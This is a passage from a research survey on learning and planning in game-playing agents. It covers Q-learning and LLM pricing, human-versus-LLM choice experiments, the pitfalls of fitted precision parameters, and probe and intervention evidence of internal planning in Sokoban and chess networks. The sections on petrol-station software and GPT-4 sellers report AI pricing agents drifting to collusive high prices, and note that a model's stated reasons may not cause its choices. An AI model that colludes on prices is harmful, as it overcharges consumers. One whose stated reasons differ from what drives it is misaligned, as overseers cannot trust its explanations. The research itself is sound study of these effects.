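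Adding noise to the equilibrium prediction doesn't explain the learners' high prices. In this game, whatever the rival charges, a price below the middle of the grid earns more than the price equally far above it. A logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE) of a single round therefore makes the lower of the two prices at least as likely as the higher one, so the average price can't exceed 1.70, the middle of the grid, however noisy the choices are. When both of Calvano and colleagues' learners settled on the same price, that price averaged about 1.79 and was above 1.70 in about four-fifths of cases. QRE also predicts that prices will keep varying randomly, but these learners repeated theirs exactly.

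Learners with memory are better compared with equilibria of the repeated game, where strategies can depend on past prices. In Calvano and colleagues' best-reply test, many pairs of learners were at or near such an equilibrium. But under the folk theorem, equilibrium prices can range from competitive to nearly monopolistic, so the theorem doesn't predict the prices these learners reached.

Spontaneous coupling departs from QRE even in a single-round game. Logit choice always gives an inferior action a probability below one half, but coupled learners invest in the shared pool most of the time. Also, Q-learning matches QRE only if learners update all their values at the same rate, which Banchio and Mantegazza's learners don't do.

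### Petrol prices in Germany

The main evidence from real markets comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. Machine-learning pricing software spread in this market after 2017. The researchers had detailed price records but no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing, such as how often it changed prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Because adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

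According to Frick's account of the study, average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had adopted the software, while a station that adopted alone saw no significant change. The increase happened gradually over a couple of years. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because a lone adopter should also have benefited if the programs had only become better at predicting demand or reducing costs.

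Learning algorithms would produce a gradual rise, but the time scale doesn't fit Q-learning from scratch. Stations changed prices about once an hour on average, so Calvano and colleagues' learners would have needed roughly a century to settle, and Frick's about six years. The vendors may have trained their programs beforehand or used faster methods, but Byrne and de Roos found that human managers in another petrol market also took a few years to coordinate on higher prices.

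Several decision rules could have produced the same margins. The software might have learned to punish price cuts, or its estimates might have become coupled. It might have followed a fixed rule for responding to rivals, which Brown and MacKay argue can raise prices without any learning. Managers could also have adjusted its settings as they saw how competitors reacted. Researchers with only price records can't examine the software's stored values and rarely see how it would respond to prices that never occurred.

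Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities and courts demand access to suspect pricing software and test it in a simulated copy of its market. Investigators could then run the tests that economists use in simulations, such as forcing a price cut and observing the response, which they can't do with human managers.

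## Behavioural experiments with large language models

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on all the text before it. Researchers test its choices by describing a game in a prompt, listing the rounds so far and asking for the next move. The network's weights don't change during the game, so the model can learn only from the history in its prompt. A "learning rate" fitted to its choices therefore describes how a fixed policy uses that history.

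### Answering at once and writing out reasoning

When a model must answer with a single letter, the network has to choose during the computation that produces that letter. When the model writes before answering, it can describe what would follow each move and compare the results, and its answer then depends on that text. The model can plan in text even if the network does not plan within a single step.

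A model's answer alone may not show whether it reasoned in text before choosing. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) tested models with no hidden reasoning stage and accepted only one-character answers. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) required written reasons before every choice. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) asked only for the move but left the models' default "thinking" on, so the models could work out each move in text that never appeared in the answer.

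| Study | Models | Text before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Plonsky | GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024 versions) | None |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024 versions); o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Written reasons |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B (tested November–December 2025) | Hidden reasoning at default settings |

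Newer models have since superseded all of these, as well as the other models in this section.

A model can also correctly work out which option to take and then take a different one. In 2025, Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma 2, a family of Google models from 2024, on repeated choices among options with noisy rewards. They told the model to calculate a score for each option, adding a bonus for options it had tried less often, and to take the one with the highest score. The largest version got the calculation right 87% of the time. When it did, it took the option with the highest score in only 21% of cases and the one with the best past average in 58%. The models also tended to settle early on the best option they had found and leave others untried, like the greedy learners in Sutton and Barto's ten-option problems. Further training by reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning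 reduced both problems.

### Choosing from feedback with a single letter

Horowitz and Plonsky gave models and 110 people tasks of a kind that psychologists use to study learning from experience. Each participant chose between two options 100 times and saw both options' payoffs after every choice. Each person did one of four tasks. The models did the same tasks in two formats, either as a continuing chat or with all past rounds listed in every prompt. For each combination of model and format, 40 simulated participants did each task.

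| Task | Option A | Option B | People choosing B | Models choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always 0 | 1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | 71% | 74–90% |
| 2 | Always 0 | −1 (90%) or 10 (10%) | 28% | 14–49% |
| 3 | 6 or 0, equally likely | 8 when A pays 6, otherwise 0 | 91% | 59–96% |
| 4 | 6 or 0, equally likely | 9 when A pays 0, otherwise 0 | 65% | 50–61% |

On these averages, the models' choices look roughly like people's. Both groups chose as if they gave rare events too little weight, taking the risky option in task 1 and avoiding it in task 2. Both also found the better option more easily in task 3, where B never pays less than A, than in task 4, where B pays less half the time.

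The order of choices shows that the models reached this result differently from people. Horowitz and Plonsky compared each choice with a simple rule that takes whichever option paid more in the previous round. Averaged over the four tasks, this rule matched 67% of people's choices and 78–91% of the models'. The rule is equivalent to learning the values of both options with a step size of 1, so that each new payoff replaces the old value. Since the risky option in task 1 pays more in 90% of rounds, a player who follows the rule takes it 90% of the time, without estimating how likely the loss is.

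In task 2, 92% of GPT-4o mini's choices in the chat format matched win-stay, lose-shift, the rule that repeats an action only after a positive payoff. The safe option always pays 0 and the risky one usually pays −1, so a player following this rule switches almost every round and takes the risky option about 53% of the time. GPT-4o mini took it 49% of the time, an average that could be mistaken for a sign that it had weighed the gamble and found it about even.

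People showed the wavy recency effect that Plonsky and Erev had described. A rare event affected their choices least three trials after it happened, and then gradually more. The models reacted strongly on the first trial after the event and hardly at all on the second. Unlike any of the models, people were also more likely to switch after a surprise. In task 1, people who had chosen the safe option switched to the risky one 58% of the time after seeing that it had just lost 10, compared with 48% after seeing that it had gained 1.

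Choosing the worse option in tasks 1 and 2 is weak evidence of poor learning, because the two options differ by only 0.1 per round on average. In task 1, a player who kept an exact average of all 100 outcomes would still end up with a higher average for the risky option 45% of the time. Task 4 is a better test, because an exact average would favour B at the end about 97% of the time. Three of the four combinations of model and format chose B only 50–55% of the time, while Gemini 1.5 Flash with the full list of rounds chose it 61% of the time and kept improving during the task.

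Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that surprises may not make language models switch because the models have no expectations about outcomes, but this is doubtful because the models are trained to predict what comes next. Their suggestion about the wave is easier to test. If the wave comes from looking for patterns, as Plonsky and Erev proposed, people should find real patterns in a sequence of payoffs, while language models, which showed no wave, should not. Wang and colleagues' later experiment with opponents that follow patterns is relevant to this prediction.

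### Longer memory with written reasons

Li and colleagues gave five models and 120 people the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws cards from four decks over 80 rounds. Two decks give large rewards but even larger occasional penalties, and the other two give smaller rewards but yield a profit in the long run. Players see only the result of the deck they chose. All five models scored higher than the people and found the profitable decks sooner.

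The researchers then fitted a standard learning model to the choices. After each round, the value E of every deck changes by

E ← A × E + u,

where u depends on the payoff for the deck just chosen and is 0 for the others. The model then chooses by softmax. All five language models had higher fitted values of A than people did, and a higher *choice consistency*, which sets the precision of the softmax.

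Li and colleagues call A the learning rate, but it multiplies the old value, so a high A preserves old payoffs for longer. With A = 0.9, a payoff from five rounds ago still has 59% of its original weight, and with A = 0.2 it has 0.03%. In the usual learning rule, a high learning rate, or step size, gives more weight to the newest payoff. Li and colleagues interpret the high values of A as reliance on the accumulated past, which is the opposite of the reliance on recent outcomes that Horowitz and Plonsky found.

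Models mostly followed the last outcome in one experiment but had longer memories than people in the other. The models came from similar families and mostly from the same period, so age alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Written reasoning could explain it. To follow the last outcome, a model only has to compare two numbers at the end of its prompt, but to compare the decks' averages, it has to collect results from many rounds, which is easier in text.

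Several other differences could also have contributed:

- Li and colleagues used larger models, and two of them, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, have training for extended reasoning.
- Horowitz and Plonsky showed the payoff of the option not taken, which makes the last round easy to compare. In the Iowa task a player must look back further just to find the last result from another deck.
- Li and colleagues told players that some decks were worse than others and that they should avoid the bad ones. Horowitz and Plonsky gave no such hint.

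Li and colleagues varied the temperature, the scoring, the story and the persona given to GPT-4o, and its behaviour stayed much the same. But they did not compare choices made with and without written reasons, so the cause remains unclear.

The comparison with people was also uneven because every prompt contained a complete record of past choices and payoffs, while people had to remember theirs. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, players had to discover a hidden card-sorting rule that changed without warning after eight correct answers in a row. The prompts for this task also included the reasons the model had written in earlier rounds. Four of the five models beat people at it, but a larger share of their mistakes than of people's came from continuing to use the old rule.

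### Rock-paper-scissors against opponents with habits

In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a player gains by predicting the opponent's next move. In equilibrium, each player picks every move a third of the time, and a player who does this can't be exploited but can't exploit anyone else either. Wang and colleagues used an existing dataset of about 129,000 choices by 411 people, who had played 300-round games against simple bots. They had each of four language models play 20 such games against each of the 15 bots, for 90,000 choices per model. A win gave 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

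Seven of the bots follow a fixed habit 90% of the time. The easiest ones either move to the next item in the cycle rock, paper, scissors or react to the player's last move. Two harder ones choose based on whether they won, lost or tied the previous round, and the hardest also considers how it moved the time before. The other eight bots look for habits in the player's moves and play whatever beats the move they predict.

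Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against both fixed-habit and adaptive bots. Much of their advantage over the fixed-habit bots came from speed, since people eventually reached similar win rates. The models did particularly well against the two bots that react to the last result, while people did little better than chance against them. Neither people nor models beat the hardest fixed-habit bot. The two hardest adaptive bots exploited people, who won less than a third of their rounds, while the models won slightly more than a third.

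GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it could not make good use of the growing history in its prompt.

These results go against Horowitz and Plonsky's prediction, at least for stronger models with hidden reasoning. The patterns were real, and three of the four models found them faster than people did. But the prompt listed every earlier round and included an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy, so patterns were easier to find than in a stream of unexplained payoffs.

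### Programs evolved to predict each move

To describe how the players differed, Wang and colleagues searched for short programs that predict each player's next move from the moves and payoffs so far. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly has a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, edit programs and keeps the more successful ones. The search started from a program that gives each move a probability of one third. The system fitted up to ten adjustable numbers in each new program to the recorded games, then scored the program on how well it predicted games not used for fitting and on how simple its code was.

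For each kind of player, the best evolved program predicted moves better than a version of experience-weighted attraction (EWA) that Wang and colleagues had extended to handle repeated play. The evolved programs predicted the moves of people and GPT OSS 120B as well as a flexible neural network did, and those of the other three models better. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned a typical probability of 0.49 to the move the model actually made, compared with 0.33 for random choice.

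The EWA version was at a disadvantage that has little to do with how EWA assigns credit. It keeps separate attractions for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds, so each history comes up fewer than four times on average in a 300-round game. Most of the evolved programs keep values for only the nine possible results of the last round. Wang and colleagues also picked the best of three searches by its score on the held-out games, which may slightly overstate how well the evolved programs perform, although they did the same for the other methods.

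They then looked at the simplest program for each player that predicted almost as well as the best one.

| Player | Values depend on | Record of the opponent's moves | Learns from moves not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Both players' last moves | How often each move occurs | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Both players' last moves | How often each move follows each previous move | Yes |
| GPT 5.1 | Both players' last moves | How often each move follows each pair of previous moves | Yes |
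| GPT OSS 120B | Nothing: one value per move | How often each move occurs | Yes |

The record of the opponent's moves serves as an opponent model. Suppose a bot cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Over many rounds it plays each move equally often, so overall frequencies don't help predict its next move. A record of what follows each move shows that paper follows rock, so the player should answer rock with scissors. A player whose record contains only overall frequencies can still beat this bot by learning that scissors has a high value after the bot plays rock, without predicting the bot's next move.

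All the programs combine stored values with a forecast of the opponent's next move, so they look one round ahead. They learn only from each round's payoff, without bootstrapping, and do not model how a move might change the opponent's later play. Wang and colleagues classify all the players as level-1 because their programs predict the opponent but do not model the opponent as predicting them. This classification is consistent with the players' limited success against the adaptive bots.

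Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models win more because they keep more detailed opponent models. Another possible reason, suggested by the fitted programs, is that these models also learn from moves they did not make. A player who does this updates all three values each round and so learns faster than one who updates only one. Learning this way might matter most against the two bots that react to the last result. Their next move depends on what both players just did, and a record of the bot's own moves only partly captures this. The fitted programs alone can't separate these explanations.

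People may consider the payoffs of moves they did not make, even though the program for people leaves those payoffs out. Camerer and Ho fitted EWA to earlier experiments and found that people give such payoffs about half weight. The search for simple code may have removed this feature because it improved prediction only a little. The program also describes the average of hundreds of people, who may have played in different ways.

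Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about mechanism that fit the data, and do not claim that people or models actually choose this way. A language model might count the opponent's moves in its hidden reasoning, or estimate them inside the network without writing anything, and the same program would describe both. The researchers disclose that they all worked for Google during the study, and Google makes the Gemini models that they compared with others.

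### Cooperation over repeated rounds

A partner's later reactions matter more in repeated cooperation games than in rock-paper-scissors against a bot with fixed habits, where a player can do well by thinking about one round at a time. In 2025, Akata and colleagues published tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model, in ten-round games with two actions, where it gave each move immediately. In the prisoner's dilemma, if its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected in every remaining round, as a player using the grim trigger strategy would.

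GPT-4 did badly in the *battle of the sexes*, in which two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. A natural solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even when its partner alternated. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. Since the model and the game stayed the same, this is more direct evidence than the comparison of Li and colleagues with Horowitz and Plonsky that writing something down first can change a choice.

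Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, proposes that language models have a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game and do not adjust it during play. The paper is a working draft by an independent researcher. It tests models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from Qwen 2.5, a 2024 family that was not trained for extended reasoning.

In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, larger models mostly guessed lower numbers, as higher-level players would, but the 3-billion-parameter version and the largest one were exceptions. The 3-billion version guessed about 0.9 when Teo stored its weights with 4 bits each and about 44.5 with 8 bits. The largest model guessed 44.4 at every temperature, which is 100 × (2/3)². A player can reach that number by ruling out every guess above 66.7 and then every guess above 44.4. It lies between level 0, at 50, and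 level 1, at 33.3, so the level-k label does not fit it well.

Teo's second game was a ten-round public goods game. In each round, four players have 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays each player 0.4 tokens. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more in that round by contributing nothing. People in the comparison data reduced their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, while contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round at every model size.

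Teo concludes from these flat paths that the models do not revise their beliefs during the game. But players who respond to one another could also produce flat paths. If each of four players contributes 5 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average contribution in the previous round, and all start at 12.5, they will stay there, because 5 + 0.6 × 12.5 = 12.5. When Teo told the largest model the others' average contribution, it responded in much this way, raising its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in the average. This is close to the range of 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate if others do.

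The evidence about the end of the game is stronger. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a known end. A player who contributes to encourage others should cut back in the last round, when there are no later rounds to influence. The model did not cut back at four of the five temperatures, even when the prompt said that this was the final round. Teo takes this to mean that the model has learned to link long-lasting games with cooperation, without working backward from the end. This may be true only of smaller models, since Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models did defect in the last round.

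Models also vary less than people, who differ in how deeply they reason. Raising the temperature makes one model's answers more random, but mainly by spreading them around a single typical answer. When Teo pooled agents with different settings, a measure of spread rose from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. A level-k or softmax model fitted to one language model's choices may therefore match the human average without matching any group of people.

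### Setting prices

In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed language models, mainly a 2023 version of GPT-4, in the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. Each round, the model received recent prices and profits, wrote down its observations and plans, and then set a price. It received these notes in the next round, so it could carry a written strategy forward.

Pairs of these sellers reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds, while Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices, which were higher when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it also reminded the model that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. The sellers often wrote in their notes about wanting to avoid a price war, and Fish and colleagues found that this concern contributed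 to the high prices.

Unlike the Q-learners, these language models could write down that a price cut would provoke the rival and then act on that prediction. But Schmied and colleagues' results suggest that a model's stated reason for a price may not always be what caused it.

### What a fitted precision measures

Researchers often summarise a model's play with the precision parameter λ from quantal response equilibrium (QRE) and treat a higher λ as a sign of greater rationality. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) gives several reasons against this practice. The paper corrects an earlier release of the same study, in which seven models played strategic games in February 2026.

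The fitted λ, which measures how sensitive a player's choices are to payoffs, depends on the units of the payoffs. If a player takes the better of two actions 73% of the time when they differ by 1 point, λ is about 1. If the researcher records the same payoffs in hundredths of a point, λ becomes 0.01, although the player has not changed. λ also depends on the sampling temperature, which divides the scores that a language model turns into probabilities. If those scores rise in proportion to payoffs, halving the temperature doubles λ.

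The fitted value also depends on what the researcher assumes the player wants and believes. In a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with messages between the players, the best-fitting λ was 0 for every model whose data could support an estimate. This would literally mean random choice, yet across rounds, 89–95% of the models' valid moves were cooperative. The payoff formula favoured defection, so steady cooperation looked like a failure to respond to payoffs. A fitted λ similarly misdescribes the player who always takes R after recording −10 for L.

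In another game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and announces a number at least as high. The player who announces the higher number earns 3 points. If a player challenges a false announcement, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the announcement is true, the challenger loses 2 and the other player gains 2. Challenging therefore breaks even on average when a third of the announcements are bluffs.

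In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3 or more, so they bluff two-thirds of the time when their number is 3 or less. A model could match that rate but bluff with the wrong numbers, and all the models the researchers could test departed from the equilibrium in this way. A single bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response equilibrium they tried.

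The ranking by λ was also a poor guide to strategic skill. GPT-4o mini had the highest estimate in this game, at 1.11, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, at 0.53. But when the researchers described the same rules in formal language instead of as a story, GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate with low numbers rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at 59%. The wording also differed in other ways, such as whether the prompt used the word "bluff", so the cause is uncertain. Still, a number that describes GPT-4o mini's play under one wording may be of little use in predicting its play under another.

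Some of the original estimates reflected a software default rather than the models' choices. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and models with hidden reasoning often used up the limit before answering, so the software filled in a default move. In the bluffing game this happened in 1,274 of the 1,280 moves recorded for Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the λ first reported for it measured the default move.

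These problems affect other fitted models too. In Li and colleagues' learning model, a higher A increases the values of frequently chosen decks, and a higher sensitivity to outcomes increases the size of all payoffs. Both make choices look more decisive, as higher precision does. Researchers can compare how well such models predict new choices, but treating each parameter as a separate trait of the player is much harder.

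### Whether reasoning leads to equilibrium

Several recent papers argue that language models play closer to equilibrium as they become more capable. Teo cites Affonso's finding that models defect in the last round, and an experiment in which leading models guessed about 18 in a game like two-thirds of the average, compared with about 37 for people. But playing closer to equilibrium is not always better. If the target is two-thirds of the average and the other players are people who guess 37 on average, the best guess is about 25, so 18 is too low. In rock-paper-scissors, the strongest models won by abandoning the equilibrium to exploit the bots.

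Game theory gives a reason to expect reasoning models to reach equilibrium with one another. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium if each player knows her own payoffs, forms beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs correctly from what she sees, and chooses the best reply over all future rounds. Her beliefs must also not rule out what the others actually do. A model that infers its opponent's strategy in writing and then works out the best reply could come close to meeting these conditions without further training.

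The experiments raise doubts about three of these conditions. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the history in its prompt grew, which suggests that it did not update well. The programs fitted to stronger models describe best replies for one round, not for all future rounds. Gemma 2 often failed to take the action that its own calculation favoured. Newer models may do better on all three, but researchers would have to test each condition separately, because a player can make an equilibrium move without meeting these conditions.

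Even if the conditions hold, the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach, and the folk theorem allows many in a repeated game. Two reasoning models could settle on cooperation or defection, or on high or low prices. Which equilibria are possible also depends on what the players know. Pechon-Elkins and Chun first compared their prisoner's dilemma results with permanent defection, the equilibrium for a game with a known last round. They withdrew the comparison because the models had not been told when the game would end, and in that case conditional cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

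## Evidence from inside trained networks

Behaviour alone rarely shows whether an agent looked ahead, because stored responses can produce the same moves. With a trained network, researchers can also record and change the internal activity that leads to each move. Some networks have learned something close to planning, although nobody designed them to plan.

### Probes and interventions

A network turns its input into a choice through a series of layers, each computing a list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as where the agent will go later. The most common kind, a linear probe, only computes weighted sums, so it can do little computation of its own. If it predicts well, the information it predicts is probably present in the network.

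A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, although the task needs no planning. A probe may also compute part of the answer itself, so researchers compare it with probes that read the raw input or a network with random weights.

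In an *intervention*, researchers change some activations and let the network continue. They can set activations to zero (*ablation*), add a pattern linked to a particular concept (*steering*), or copy in activations from a different input (*activation patching*). If behaviour changes in the way expected from the supposed plan, the network's choices depend on that activity, at least in the cases tested. Any large disturbance can alter behaviour, so researchers also need to try random changes as a comparison.

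### A Sokoban agent with no built-in planner

In the version of Sokoban that Bush and colleagues used, an agent moves around walls on an 8 × 8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Their agent uses Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is *recurrent*, meaning that it carries internal activity from one step to the next. It has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*. The agent has no explicit model of the game and no search procedure, and it learned from 250 million steps of model-free training. Guez and colleagues had already argued from behaviour that such agents plan, since they rival agents with built-in planners and perform better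 when given extra time to compute.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later and, if so, from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction.

Each of the two facts can be up, down, left, right or never. A linear probe that read only the 32 activations for one square predicted both facts far better than a probe that read the board itself. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely improved the predictions, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

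Together, the probe's predictions trace paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, several paths grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. This resembles *bidirectional search*, a planning method that works from the start and the goal at the same time. In some levels, a direct route appears first, then a longer one replaces it because the direct route is not feasible. In others, the agent changes which target a box will go to. Bush and colleagues take these revisions as signs that the agent evaluates its plans, but the revisions are selected examples, which makes them weaker evidence than the probe scores.

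To test the effect of extra thinking time, Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 more ticks. During that time, the plan that the probe read from the agent's activity predicted its later actions steadily better. They also tested versions of the agent saved during early training, and found that those with more readable plans gained more from the extra time. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that a DRC agent's solve rate rises by 4.7% if it receives the first observation ten times before acting. A table of stored values would gain nothing from waiting, because the same board would always give the same answer.

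The intervention experiments used levels with a short and a long route, where the agent would normally take the short one. Each intervention added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the agent in 200 levels and for a box in another 200.

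| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, patterns from the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, patterns from the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely, but the probe's patterns did much better in every layer. The decoded plans therefore affect what the agent does. These interventions don't show that the agent compares plans by their consequences. The only evidence Bush and colleagues have for that is their examples of revised paths.

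### How the Sokoban network builds a path

Taufeeque and colleagues supply much of the missing evidence by examining the weights of another DRC network. Its three layers have 96 *channels* in all, each a grid with one activation per square. In 59 of these, which they call *path channels*, they could read the plan without a probe. For example, a high activation in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

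Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

The network builds its plan in four overlapping stages:

1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent activate nearby squares, which starts short path segments.
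2. Other weights extend the segments square by square. They favour straight lines, so a path mostly turns when it can't continue straight.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a segment and erase its last few steps. Another route can then take over.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

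The weights in the second stage encode which square each move leads to, so the network has learned part of a model of the game through model-free training. The third stage resembles bootstrapping in Q-learning because both pass information about later steps back to earlier ones, but Q-learning does this over repeated experience, whereas the network does it between seeing the board and moving.

Taufeeque and colleagues liken the path activations to action values, except that the activations don't fall as a path gets longer, even though the agent loses 0.1 points with each step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects box and target first. The researchers used this dependence on which route connects first to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

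The agent also influences how long it computes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the agent learns to "pace" before acting, and Taufeeque and colleagues add that its plan changes faster while it paces.

The same mechanisms appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained independently. But all five have an architecture that suits Sokoban, since the grid of activations matches the board and the same weights apply at every square. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet agent, which has a different architecture, and in DRC agents playing a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

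### Look-ahead in a chess network

Strong chess programs normally search through many continuations. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on position evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish, and it played very well without any search procedure. This shows that a program can play strong chess without searching outside its network, but it doesn't show whether the network looks ahead internally.

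*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined a similar network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines its network with search. The study used the network without search. On its own, the network had a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess and was at least as strong as Ruoss and colleagues' network. It is a transformer, like most language models, and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

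The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal activity at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Doing this in layer 10 at the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the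 altered square and the first move's destination.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the later move's destination to the first move's destination. Zeroing this connection, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A simple probe identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

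The puzzles were unusually likely to require look-ahead, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also studied only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) later reported in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although how far it looked varied greatly with the position.

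Unlike the Sokoban agent, Leela's network was trained to reproduce the results of searches by an earlier version of the program, so it learned from the output of planning. Its look-ahead is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can learn to plan from reward alone. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' network may also look ahead, but they did not test this.

### When look-ahead doesn't determine the move

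A network may find the right move by looking ahead and still choose another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after any given layer. In some puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Using selection criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles* and 23,601 that the network solved.

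The look-ahead mechanism still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Activity at the later move's destination affected the probability of the correct first move, and a probe identified the later move with up to 79% accuracy, versus 90% in solved puzzles. But 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of them the network replaced a forcing move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a general preference for safe play that overrides the look-ahead in the last layers.

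The researchers tested the explanation by steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved. But it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making the network more aggressive, which suits puzzles, rather than from removing an override.

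Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training objective did not cause the network's errors. The network also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose, so trying both moves and comparing the estimates would nearly always have favoured the correct one.

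### Value-learning signals in a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for signs of Q-learning inside Meta's Llama 3 70B while the model learned from rewards listed in its prompt.

The first task was a simplified two-step task with no random transitions. A first choice between left and right led to one of two states, and a second choice there determined the reward. Llama played 30 rounds in each of 100 runs, with random actions in the first seven rounds. Q-learning fitted its choices better than a learner that ignores later rewards did, though the typical probability Q-learning assigned to each choice was only about 2–3% higher.

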